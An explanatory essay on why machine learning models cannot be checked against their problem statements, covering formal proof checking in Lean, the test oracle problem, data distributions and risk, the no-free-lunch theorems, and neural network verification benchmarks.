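# Why a machine learning model cannot be checked against its problem statement, and how testing takes the place of checking

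## Checking an answer and testing a model

In machine learning, a computer fits a function to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The fitted function is called a model, and every speech recogniser and chatbot contains one. Before relying on a model, people usually test it by running it on examples and counting the mistakes. Some other fields have stronger assurance. A mathematician can put a proof through a program that checks every step, and a cryptographer can confirm a claimed factorisation with one multiplication. Both checks require only the problem and the proposed answer. There is usually no such check for a model, so a large practice of testing has developed instead.

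### Problems that come with a check

Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while, but checking the proposal "83 and 97" takes one multiplication, no matter who proposed the numbers or how they got them.

The gap between the difficulty of finding factors and that of checking them widens as the numbers grow, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on that gap. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an RSA key starts from two large secret primes whose product is public, and recovering the primes from the product is exceptionally hard. In September 2026 an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, with Claude coordinating the computing capacity. In *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting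 crypto crack?*, Hall asks whether the researcher who factored RSA-260, a well-known challenge number, really used only "good old pencil and paper". Even if the method is in doubt, anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together and comparing the result with the original number.

The general question behind this, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer that can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem can also quickly find one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check. They report that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, though the question was still open in late November 2026.

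Proofs can be checked in the same way if they are written out in enough detail. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that software generally does it. Lean is one such program, and also the language in which people write proofs for it. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean is built around a small trusted component, the kernel, and that a proof counts only once the kernel has checked it. The kernel might have a bug, so Lean's developers recommend also exporting each proof and running it through several outside checkers, in the hope that no two share the same mistake.

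In November 2026 the Lean community used this machinery to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved it together with Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The community certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement and not an easier one. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the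 Riemann Hypothesis*, logged some of the running times. One independent checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds to check the whole proof on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80.

None of this depended on how Alpöge and Claude had found the proof, or on whether anyone understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, welcomed the verified proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) and predicted that getting from there to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

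A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed and rejects only attempts to prove it.

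A Lean expert spots that slip at once, but longer statements are harder to check. One formal version of the classification of finite simple groups rests on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. So a certificate from Lean is only as good as somebody's reading of the statement. Still, the statement is a finite text that people can read and argue about.

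### From an answer to a model

A developer might propose a neural network for the task "transcribe speech". The network is defined by a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for each recording. Multiplying the proposed factors and comparing the product with the original number settles whether a factorization is right, but the task "transcribe speech" provides no such procedure for accepting one set of weights and rejecting another.

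Claude is also a machine learning model, but people could check its proof because the proof answered a fully stated problem. Lean's certificate covers only that proof, though. How often Claude gets proofs right is a question about the model, like how often a recogniser gets words right.

Learning theory has a few terms that make "good" precise for a model. The model is a function h from inputs to outputs, fitted to data; theorists also call it a hypothesis. An input x, say a recording, has a correct output y, its transcript. The data distribution, D, consists of the probabilities with which inputs and their correct outputs occur in the place where people use or test the model. A loss is a number for how bad a single output is. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, though for transcripts the share of wrong words is often more useful. The risk of a model is its average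 loss over the data distribution:

R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)]

where E stands for the expected value when somebody draws the pair (x, y) at random from D.

Suppose a recogniser for spoken commands gets 70% of its recordings from quiet rooms, 20% from the street and 10% from bad phone lines, and transcribes 2%, 10% and 30% of these wrongly, respectively. With a loss of 1 for each wrong transcript, the risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.064, or about one command in sixteen. Nearly half of that risk comes from the phone lines, which supply only a tenth of the recordings. The same weights would have a different risk if the mix of recordings changed.

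*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines a model's correctness as the probability that its output matches the true label. This equals 1 minus the risk when the loss is 0 or 1. The survey describes D as the distribution of "future unknown data". The percentages in the example above are invented, and a real developer has no way to look them up. The developer does have recordings with transcripts, and usually splits them into a training set, from which the learning program fits the weights, and a held-out test set, which the developer keeps away from training. The average loss on the test set serves as an estimate of the risk.

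Multiplying two factors and running Lean's kernel are both verification, which establishes by proof or computation that a solution meets a written specification. Averaging the loss over a test set is empirical validation, which estimates by observation how well a model does its job. Verification gives a yes or no that holds for everything the specification covers, while empirical validation gives a number, with some uncertainty, for conditions like those in which somebody made the observations. Verifying that a model's risk is below 5 per cent would require D itself, which people know only through samples. Some narrower properties of a model can be proved, but Zhang and colleagues note that verification usually needs access to the model's internals and works poorly on large systems. Testing handles large systems better but is never complete.

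Two research communities use the word "testing" differently, which causes some confusion, as Marijan and Gotlieb point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022). In machine learning, it means estimating a model's accuracy, typically on a dataset. Software engineers use it more broadly to mean searching for faults in a whole system, including in its reliability and efficiency. Software engineers had also faced a version of the recogniser's difficulty decades earlier, with programs that did not learn from data.

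### The test oracle problem

To test a program, an engineer runs it on some input and compares the output with the correct one. Software engineers call the source of the correct output a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. They formally define a test oracle as a function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. The function may be partial, meaning that it returns no value for some records. For a program that squares its input, the oracle is easy to write. It accepts output o for input i exactly when o = i².

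Barr and colleagues also define the ground truth, a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. An actual oracle is unsound if it accepts some incorrect behaviour, and incomplete if it rejects some correct behaviour. They write that test oracles generally cannot be both sound and complete.

Not every program can be checked as easily as the squaring program. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, for which no oracle exists or the correct output is impractically hard to work out. Large physical simulations are often non-testable, since people run them to learn things they cannot find out otherwise. Zhang and colleagues quote a remark by Weyuker and a co-author, Davis, that anyone who already had the correct output would have no reason to write such a program.

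Engineers have partial remedies. One is the pseudo-oracle, a separate program that meets the same specification. If the two programs disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong because, as Marijan and Gotlieb warn, the same error can turn up in several implementations. Another remedy is metamorphic testing, which relies on a known relation between outputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 but does know that sin(π − x) equals sin(x), so a program that returns clearly different values for the two has a fault. With a speech recogniser, the tester could turn the volume up a little and expect the same transcript. Such tests catch some faults but miss others. For example, a recogniser that returned "hello" for every recording would pass the volume test.

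Zhang and colleagues call machine learning a "particularly pernicious" instance of the oracle problem. Marijan and Gotlieb give non-determinism as one reason. A learned system may return different outputs for the same input on different runs, or change as it takes in new data. This looks like the lesser reason, because a developer can freeze the weights and switch off the randomness. The same recording will then always produce the same transcript, but the tester still won't know whether it is right.

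Their other, more fundamental point is that programmers build ordinary software deductively, whereas a learned system gets its logic from training data. Even a non-testable simulation is usually based on equations that a reviewer can compare with the code. A speech recogniser has no document that specifies which sound waves count as the word "seven". Developers turned to learning from examples largely because nobody could write one.

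A person can easily label any single recording by listening to it and typing the words. Companies usually buy such labels from outside labelling firms, which can be expensive, according to Zhang and colleagues. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) cites a more radical view, that the only possible oracle is the end user. Either way, each label gives the answer for only one recording, so even a million labels don't provide a rule for the next one.

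In practice, the data stand in for the specification. In requirements engineering, the field concerned with what software is supposed to do, *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats the model as "a learned specification derived from data". *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes how teams that build on large language models increasingly write their requirements directly as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and pass thresholds, which it calls the "executable specification". A team can run this specification every time the system changes, an advantage over a vague paragraph in a planning document. But somebody still has to decide what goes into the datasets. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that specifying the training data remains an open challenge,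 and argues that a team must define the context in which a model is supposed to work before it can test whether the model withstands a change of context.

Mistakes in this kind of specification are also harder to notice. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is two lines of code, and Lean would have rejected every proof of it. But if a labelling firm mishears thousands of speakers with a Glasgow accent, the learning program fits the wrong transcripts as easily as the right ones. If the test set comes from the same firm, the model then scores well for repeating the errors.

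## Why the problem statement does not settle which model is good

Someone with a speech recogniser's weights, the instruction "transcribe speech" and unlimited computing power still cannot work out how good the recogniser is. The argument has four steps.

1. A model is good at its task to the extent that its risk, the average loss over the data distribution D, is low.
2. Risk depends on D as well as on the model.
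3. The problem statement, meaning the description of the task that people have before they see any data, usually leaves D open. "Transcribe speech" mentions no accents or microphones, and no proportions in which they turn up.
4. So the problem statement and the model together do not determine how good the model is.

Step 2 follows from the definition of risk. Step 1, which equates quality with low risk, is easier to dispute, since anyone can point to a single mistake a recogniser has made. But one mistake is weak evidence against a system that its makers expect to be wrong now and then. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) argues that a fault in a learned model usually shows only in its behaviour over many examples. In one of its exercises, the student has to test a function that returns x² for most inputs and find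 the percentage of the time it does. The student can check each output by squaring x, but the percentage is harder to determine. If the function failed only on negative numbers, the percentage would depend on what share of the student's inputs were negative.

The distribution D does not matter in two cases. A model that never errs has zero risk under every distribution, and a model that does at least as well as another on every input is at least as good under every distribution. But Ackerman and colleagues do not expect anyone to find a learned model that is always correct, and two models trained in different ways will often do poorly on different inputs.

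### Two recognisers and two customers

In an invented example, two speech recognisers are tested on recordings from quiet rooms and from bad phone lines. Model 1 gets 99% of the quiet-room recordings right and 60% of the phone-line recordings. Model 2 gets 80% of the quiet-room recordings right and 90% of the phone-line recordings. A dictation company, whose customers mostly sit in offices, gets 90% of its recordings from quiet rooms, while a call centre gets only 20% of its recordings from them.

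For the dictation company, model 1 scores 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. The other scores work out in the same way:

| Share of type A recordings | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (dictation company) | 95.1% | 81.0% |
| 20% (call centre) | 67.8% | 88.0% |

The ranking reverses because it depends on the share of type A recordings. If that share is p, model 1 scores 60 + 39p per cent and model 2 scores 90 − 10p per cent, so the scores are equal when p = 30/49, or about 61 per cent. Model 1 is better above that share, and model 2 is better below it. The two companies could therefore have written the same problem statement and each been right to buy a different model.

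The example leaves out a fact about the customers, and more computing power would not have supplied it. The example already gives each model's exact accuracy on each type of input, which is more than any real buyer has.

The same thing happens with categories less clearly defined than "quiet" and "phone line". Another of Ackerman and colleagues' exercises concerns a self-driving car trained on traffic in Tokyo. Its manufacturer claims that it can also drive in large European cities because they are similar. "Drive in a large city" describes the job in both places, but whether the car drives well in Europe depends on which similarities affect its driving. The student has to devise an experiment to find out.

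D also contains the correct outputs, which can be less definite than they look. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A vehicle labelled "golf cart" could pass for a tractor, a picture that fits both "rooster" and "peacock" is labelled only "rooster", and a pie is labelled "pizza". When the same input could have more than one label, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong. Its error rate is called the Bayes error rate. If a tenth of the photographs were equally likely to have either of two labels and the rest were certain, the best possible classifier would still get 5% wrong. So the instruction "name the object in the picture" does not determine whether 90% accuracy is poor or close to the best possible.

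### One medical test at two base rates

A diagnostic test also sorts inputs into classes. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease, and 90% specificity, meaning it is negative for 90% of people who don't. A patient who tests positive wants to know the chance that they have the disease, which doctors call the positive predictive value.

In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 10,000 tests produce 4,500 true positives and 500 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 90%. If the same test, with the same error rates, is used to screen 10,000 people from a population in which 1% have the disease, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 90 of the 1,080 people with a positive result are ill, so the positive predictive value is about 8%.

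The test's accuracy is also the same in both settings, at 90%. Calling everybody healthy would be right 99% of the time in the screened population, where the base rate is lower, but only 50% of the time in the specialist clinic. Judged by accuracy alone, this useless method is better than the test in the screened population.

Few doctors would accept that ranking, because it counts a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. If a missed illness counts 20 times as much, the real test has a total loss of 10 × 20 + 990 = 1,190 in the screened population, and the rival has 100 × 20 = 2,000. The real test has the lower loss whenever a missed illness counts more than 11 times as much as a false alarm.

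So the instruction "detect the disease" specifies neither the loss nor the distribution. The loss is easier to specify, because a hospital can decide how much worse it considers a missed illness than a false alarm, whereas someone has to count how many people have the disease.

### What data alone can settle

Training data can supply what the problem statement leaves out, but only together with some assumption about the inputs that nobody has seen yet. The best-known results on this are the "no free lunch" theorems. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training data. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, any two algorithms beat each other in equally many possible situations, when those situations are suitably weighted.

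The proof works by counting, as a small example from *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows. Bowls of oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and each of these eight kinds is either tasty (T) or not (N). Suppose a learner has tasted five kinds and has to predict the other three. Whatever the first five were like, the other three could turn out in eight ways. The table counts the correct predictions of two learners, one that predicts TTT for the three untasted kinds and one that predicts NNT.

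| True labels of the three bowls | Correct with TTT | Correct with NNT |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 0 |
| TNT | 2 | 2 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 1 |
| NNT | 1 | 3 |
| NNN | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other prediction also averages 1.5 out of 3, the same as flipping a coin, because for any one bowl, four of the eight labellings agree with the prediction and four disagree. This holds however the learner arrived at the prediction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general version. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then k^(n−m) labellings fit the data. For any unseen input, each possible label appears in exactly 1/k of these labellings.

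Their own example is less obviously contrived. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, including 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Almost everybody would guess that it returns 0 for 0, which is correct if the function returns every input unchanged. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits all three observations, but it returns 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. People prefer the simpler rule, but the three observations are not evidence for it over the others.

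The theorem also covers methods for choosing among algorithms. In cross-validation, a developer holds back part of the data, tries several learning algorithms on it and keeps the one that does best. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that does worst, yet over all possible cases it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, admits that it is difficult to produce cases in which anti-cross-validation wins, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

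Testing can still provide evidence about a model, although the theorem seems to imply that passing a test on one bowl is no evidence about the next. The theorem concerns only inputs that the learner has not seen. Learning theory, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, normally measures risk as an average over all inputs, and a random sample from D is informative about that average whatever the labels are. If the labels of a billion inputs were coin flips, hardly any model would do well on a long random test. Models do pass such tests, which is a reason to doubt that the labels are like coin flips.

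### Hume's problem and the reply from real data

The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1739–40 that we have "no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond those we have experienced. Philosophers call this the problem of induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct Hume's argument in two parts. Logic alone cannot show that induction works, because supposing that it fails involves no contradiction. Experience cannot show it either, because reasoning from past success to future success is already induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the no-free-lunch theorems to the part about logic.

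A developer can't justify preferring simple rules by pointing out that they have worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose the developer has the complete, correct labelling of every problem so far, and the next problem is treated as the unseen input. By the same count as before, every possible labelling of the next problem fits the record equally well. Evolution doesn't remove the difficulty. In their toy model, creatures start out with functions chosen at random from all the possible ones, and selection removes those that give a wrong answer on any of the first three days. On the fourth day, the survivors do no better than chance.

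The usual reply is that these counts treat all labellings as equally likely, which they are not in real problems. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, critics were already objecting in 1995 that learning is impossible in a world where all labellings are equally likely. Unsurprisingly, all algorithms would do equally badly there.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the assumption that labels are random by trying to compress the labels of real datasets. Random labels almost never compress. The chance of shortening a random string of bits by 100 bits or more is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, and used the networks' predictions to store the labels in less space. Even counting the compressed network and the code for unpacking it, the result was far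 smaller than the original labels, so they could reject the assumption with extremely high confidence. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. These networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones.

This rules out equal likelihood as a description of real data. According to the 2020 chapter, Wolpert never advocated it but used it as a tool for comparing algorithms. The chapter adds that, for algorithms that search for good solutions, knowing the distribution is not uniform is not enough by itself to determine which algorithm to use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert still needs to justify averaging uniformly. They keep a weaker theorem that does not require uniform averaging: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another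 algorithm does well. So a learner has to make some assumption beyond the data.

It is less clear which assumption this is, or why it should be true. Many researchers say that networks tend to learn simple functions and that this tendency suits the world. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, consider several justifications. The world may be simple, though they find that hard to believe as a general claim. The way people collect and organise data may leave simple patterns in it. Or the tendency may suit only some fields, such as image recognition. They consider the debate far from settled.

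Sterkenburg and Grünwald are drawn to a more local view, taken partly from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inference from data requires some assumption, but there need not be one assumption behind all of them. A developer who fits a recogniser for a call centre has to assume something about that call centre's callers, but need not assume anything about nature as a whole.

The four-step argument holds even if the reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is completely right. In the example of the two recognisers, every recording can have a definite correct transcript. However orderly the world is, a 90% share of quiet recordings and a 20% share are both ordinary, and the model that is better under one is worse under the other. A buyer cannot work out which share to expect from any general fact about the simplicity of real data.

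### Writing the distribution into the statement

The problem statement could include the missing information. Instead of "transcribe speech", it could specify exactly which recordings occur, how often, and the correct transcript of each. It would then determine D, and step 3 of the argument would be false.

For some tasks, a model can be checked against its problem statement. Suppose the task is to add two whole numbers, each drawn at random from 0 to 999 with equal probability. There are a million possible pairs. A computer can run a neural network on all of them, compare each answer with the true sum and divide the number of errors by a million. The result is the network's exact risk, verified without any data from the world, and anyone who doubts it can repeat the calculation.

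Larger tasks of this kind are harder only because they require more computation. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 50 digits, far too many to try. Renggli and colleagues note that even when people know the distribution, the exact risk is often intractable to calculate. In some cases a proof about the network can cover all the inputs at once. Otherwise, a program that generates the task can keep producing fresh examples with correct answers until the estimated risk is as close to the true risk as anyone wants.

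A buyer can even force speech recognition into this form by declaring in the contract that a particular file of 10,000 recordings is the whole task and that each recording counts equally. A model's score on the file then gives its exact risk. But a program that stored the 10,000 transcripts and looked them up would score 100%, and it would be useless for future recordings, which the buyer wanted the model to transcribe.

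For those, the buyer has to write down a distribution that describes the world. The statement can say that 90% of the recordings will come from quiet rooms, but that figure is a forecast and may be wrong. In formal verification, engineers traditionally prove that a program M has a property P, written M ⊨ P, and often add assumptions about the program's environment, E. For learned models, Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, proposes writing D, M ⊨ P, which makes the assumptions about the data, D, explicit.

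Wing then asks, "How can we trust the specification of D?" The specification may rest on the same assumptions as the model. Suppose a team believes that 90% of recordings come from quiet rooms. It chooses model 1 for that reason, writes the same 90% into the specification and correctly calculates an error rate of 4.9%. If the customer turns out to be the call centre, the error rate is 32.2%. Repeating the calculation would not have exposed the problem, because the mistake was in the assumed 90%.

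Wing suggests two ways to break the circle. One is to check the specification of D separately with statistical tools. The other is to start with a specification small enough for people to inspect by hand, then refine it step by step. Both seem sensible, but neither lets a reader confirm the description of the world just by reading it. Statistical checks require observations of the world, and a person inspecting a small specification has to know what the world is like.

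Carbone (2022), in *When not to use machine learning*, describes a simple check of this kind. Someone mixes the data that the model was built on with data from the place where it will work, draws examples at random, and tries to tell which source each came from. If this is easy, the two distributions differ. But they may differ even when the person can't tell, and Carbone warns that changes no human can see sometimes make a model fail completely. So the check can show that a specification of D is wrong, but not that it is right. A cleverer procedure would face a similar limit, because any procedure for judging whether a specification is adequate relies on a further specification of what to check and what counts as adequate (*The frame problem in quantitative practice*, 2026).

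Ordinary verification has this problem too. As Wing points out, someone who proves that a program works in a given environment also has to assume that the description of the environment is correct. Lean's users have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. But an engineer can check the description of a device driver's environment by reading the operating system, which other programmers wrote, and a theorem about prime numbers has no environment to describe. A speech recogniser's environment is people talking, and nobody can look up how they will talk next year.

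A problem statement can still help if it gives a range instead of an exact figure. Wing argues that we should not want to prove a property for all distributions, since a model is only meant to work for some, and that the task is to specify which ones. A buyer choosing between the two recognisers might be unable to defend the figure of 90% for the share of quiet recordings, but be quite sure that the share lies between 80% and 95%. Model 1 is better throughout that range, scoring at least 91.2% while model 2 scores at most 82%. If the buyer can only say "between 50% and 70%", the range includes 61%, where the two models score the same, so it does not determine which model is better. In both cases the range is a claim about the customers. The accuracy figures for each type of recording are also claims about the customers, because quiet rooms differ.

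When the simulated world is the whole task, the simulator's code fixes the distribution. But scientists often train models on simulated measurements, which are easy to produce, and then apply the models to real experiments, whose distribution the code does not fix. Carbone's examples come from x-ray absorption, in which researchers infer the structure of a material from how it absorbs x-rays. Simulated data are accurate enough for estimating the size of nanoparticles but work much less well across a varied collection of crystals. Even a very precise value for a model's risk on the simulated crystals would not settle how well it does in the laboratory. Carbone says there is no feasible way to validate the model without enough labelled data from the real setting.

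If a problem statement gives the loss and the distribution explicitly, including the correct outputs, then the statement and the model determine the risk, and the only obstacle is computation. If the statement leaves the distribution open, they generally do not determine the risk, or even which of two imperfect models is better. If the distribution is somebody's description of the world, based on samples, the calculated risk is correct for that description but holds for the world only as far as the description is accurate. People can find out how accurate it is only by collecting more data.

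## What can be proved without new data

A speech recogniser's risk depends on who will talk to it, but some statements about a model do not involve its users. One example is "turning this recording up by as much as 5% never changes the transcript". Its truth depends only on the recording and the weights, so a computer can in principle settle it without further data.

### Proving a property of a network

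Researchers call this neural network verification. It starts with a property, which is a condition on the inputs and a condition the outputs must then meet. A common property is local robustness, which means that no change smaller than r to a given input changes the label the network assigns.

A program called a verifier then tries to decide whether the property holds, for example by turning the network into constraints. In many networks, each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The weighted sum becomes an equation, and the ReLU becomes a choice between two equations. The verifier adds the constraint that the label changes, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies all the constraints. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver can show that none exists, the property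 holds. The search is hard because 300 ReLU units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of choices, or about 10⁹⁰.

It is usually quicker to push bounds through the network, layer by layer. Take an invented network with two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

The label is "speech" if y is positive and "noise" otherwise. At a = b = 1, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and y is 3, so the label is "speech". If a and b can each move by up to 0.4, both range from 0.6 to 1.4. Their sum then lies between 1.2 and 2.8, and their difference between −0.8 and 0.8, which the ReLU limits to between 0 and 0.8. So y is at least 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Since this is above 0, the calculation proves that the label stays "speech" for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

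With larger changes the bounds get looser:

| r | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Range of y from the bounds | Lowest y the network really gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0 to 1.2 | −0.6 to 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0 to 1.6 | −1.8 to 6.2 | −0.2 |

At r = 0.6 the bounds allow y to fall to −0.6, but only by combining the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. No input produces both, because the smallest h₁ needs a = 0.4 and the largest h₂ needs a = 1.6. The verifier can still prove the label safe by splitting the problem into two cases. If a is at most b, then h₂ is 0 and y is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If a is larger than b, then y simplifies to a + 3b − 1, which is at least 0.4 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.6. At r = 0.8 splitting cannot help, because the input a = b = 0.2 gives y = −0.2 and the label "noise", which anyone can confirm by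 running the network once.

Bounds like these may be too wide but are never too narrow, so if the overestimated range satisfies a property, the real network must satisfy it too (*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, 2026). If the overestimated range fails, the real network may still satisfy the property, and the verifier has to split the problem further. That can take too long, so a run ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

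### How far verifiers have got

The first verifier for neural networks, from 2010, worked only on networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units (Goodfellow and Papernot, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, 2017). An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has tracked progress since 2020. The 2025 round had eight teams (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and the latest, in 2026, had eleven (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines case-splitting with bounds that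 account for how each unit depends on the inputs, which makes them tighter than plain intervals.

These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| What the network does | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
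| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifies photographs (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Properties other than robustness can also be proved. Some require a network to be monotonic, so that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Others require a controller to keep a drone stable, or limit how far a network's plan for running a power grid may break constraints such as the maximum flow on a line.

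The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a network's properties. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved every property on it, though some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have the same basic design as large language models, but with only two or three layers and under a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters. The winner ran out of time on 77 of the 200 transformer problems.

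Better engineering is unlikely to remove all such failures. One of the benchmarks converts logic puzzles called 3-SAT into small ReLU networks, so that each puzzle has a solution exactly when its network has a certain kind of input. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. That would prove that P equals NP, which most theorists do not expect to be true.

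Verifiers can also be wrong. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply the input, which the organisers then run through the network. They have no comparable check for a reported proof, because the tools don't supply anything like a Lean file. Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave only one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be real progress, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so few of those left could expose a false claim of proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

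A proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can get either label, depending on the software that runs the network.

### Robust and wrong

Local robustness means that a network gives the same label to every input near a given one. It does not establish that the label is correct, which has to be determined separately. For example, a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust because no change to an image alters its label, and a verifier would prove this immediately.

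Even with correct labels, the proof covers only the neighbourhoods chosen for it. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that nobody can list all the inputs around which a classifier should be stable, because nobody can imagine every future input, and they called the neighbourhoods "somewhat arbitrary". Researchers use small boxes around an image, within which each pixel can change only slightly, because people agree that everything inside looks the same. But if a pedestrian in the image takes one step to the left, the new image is outside the box.

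Developers often summarise many such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly after small changes. One network in the 2026 competition labels 83.54% of a set of test photographs correctly, and its certified accuracy is 66.04% for changes of up to 2/255 in the brightness of each pixel. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, ordinary accuracy is 57.19% and certified accuracy is 35.49%. Although each proof is certain, the percentages are averages over a held-out test set, so they depend on the data distribution as much as ordinary accuracy does.

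We cannot prove the property we really want, that the network answers "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, because there is no formal definition of which images show one, just as there is none of which sound waves count as the word "seven". The collision-avoidance networks are easier because their inputs are five numbers that describe the positions and movements of aircraft, so engineers can write rules about them directly. Three tools settled all 186 of the collision-avoidance problems.

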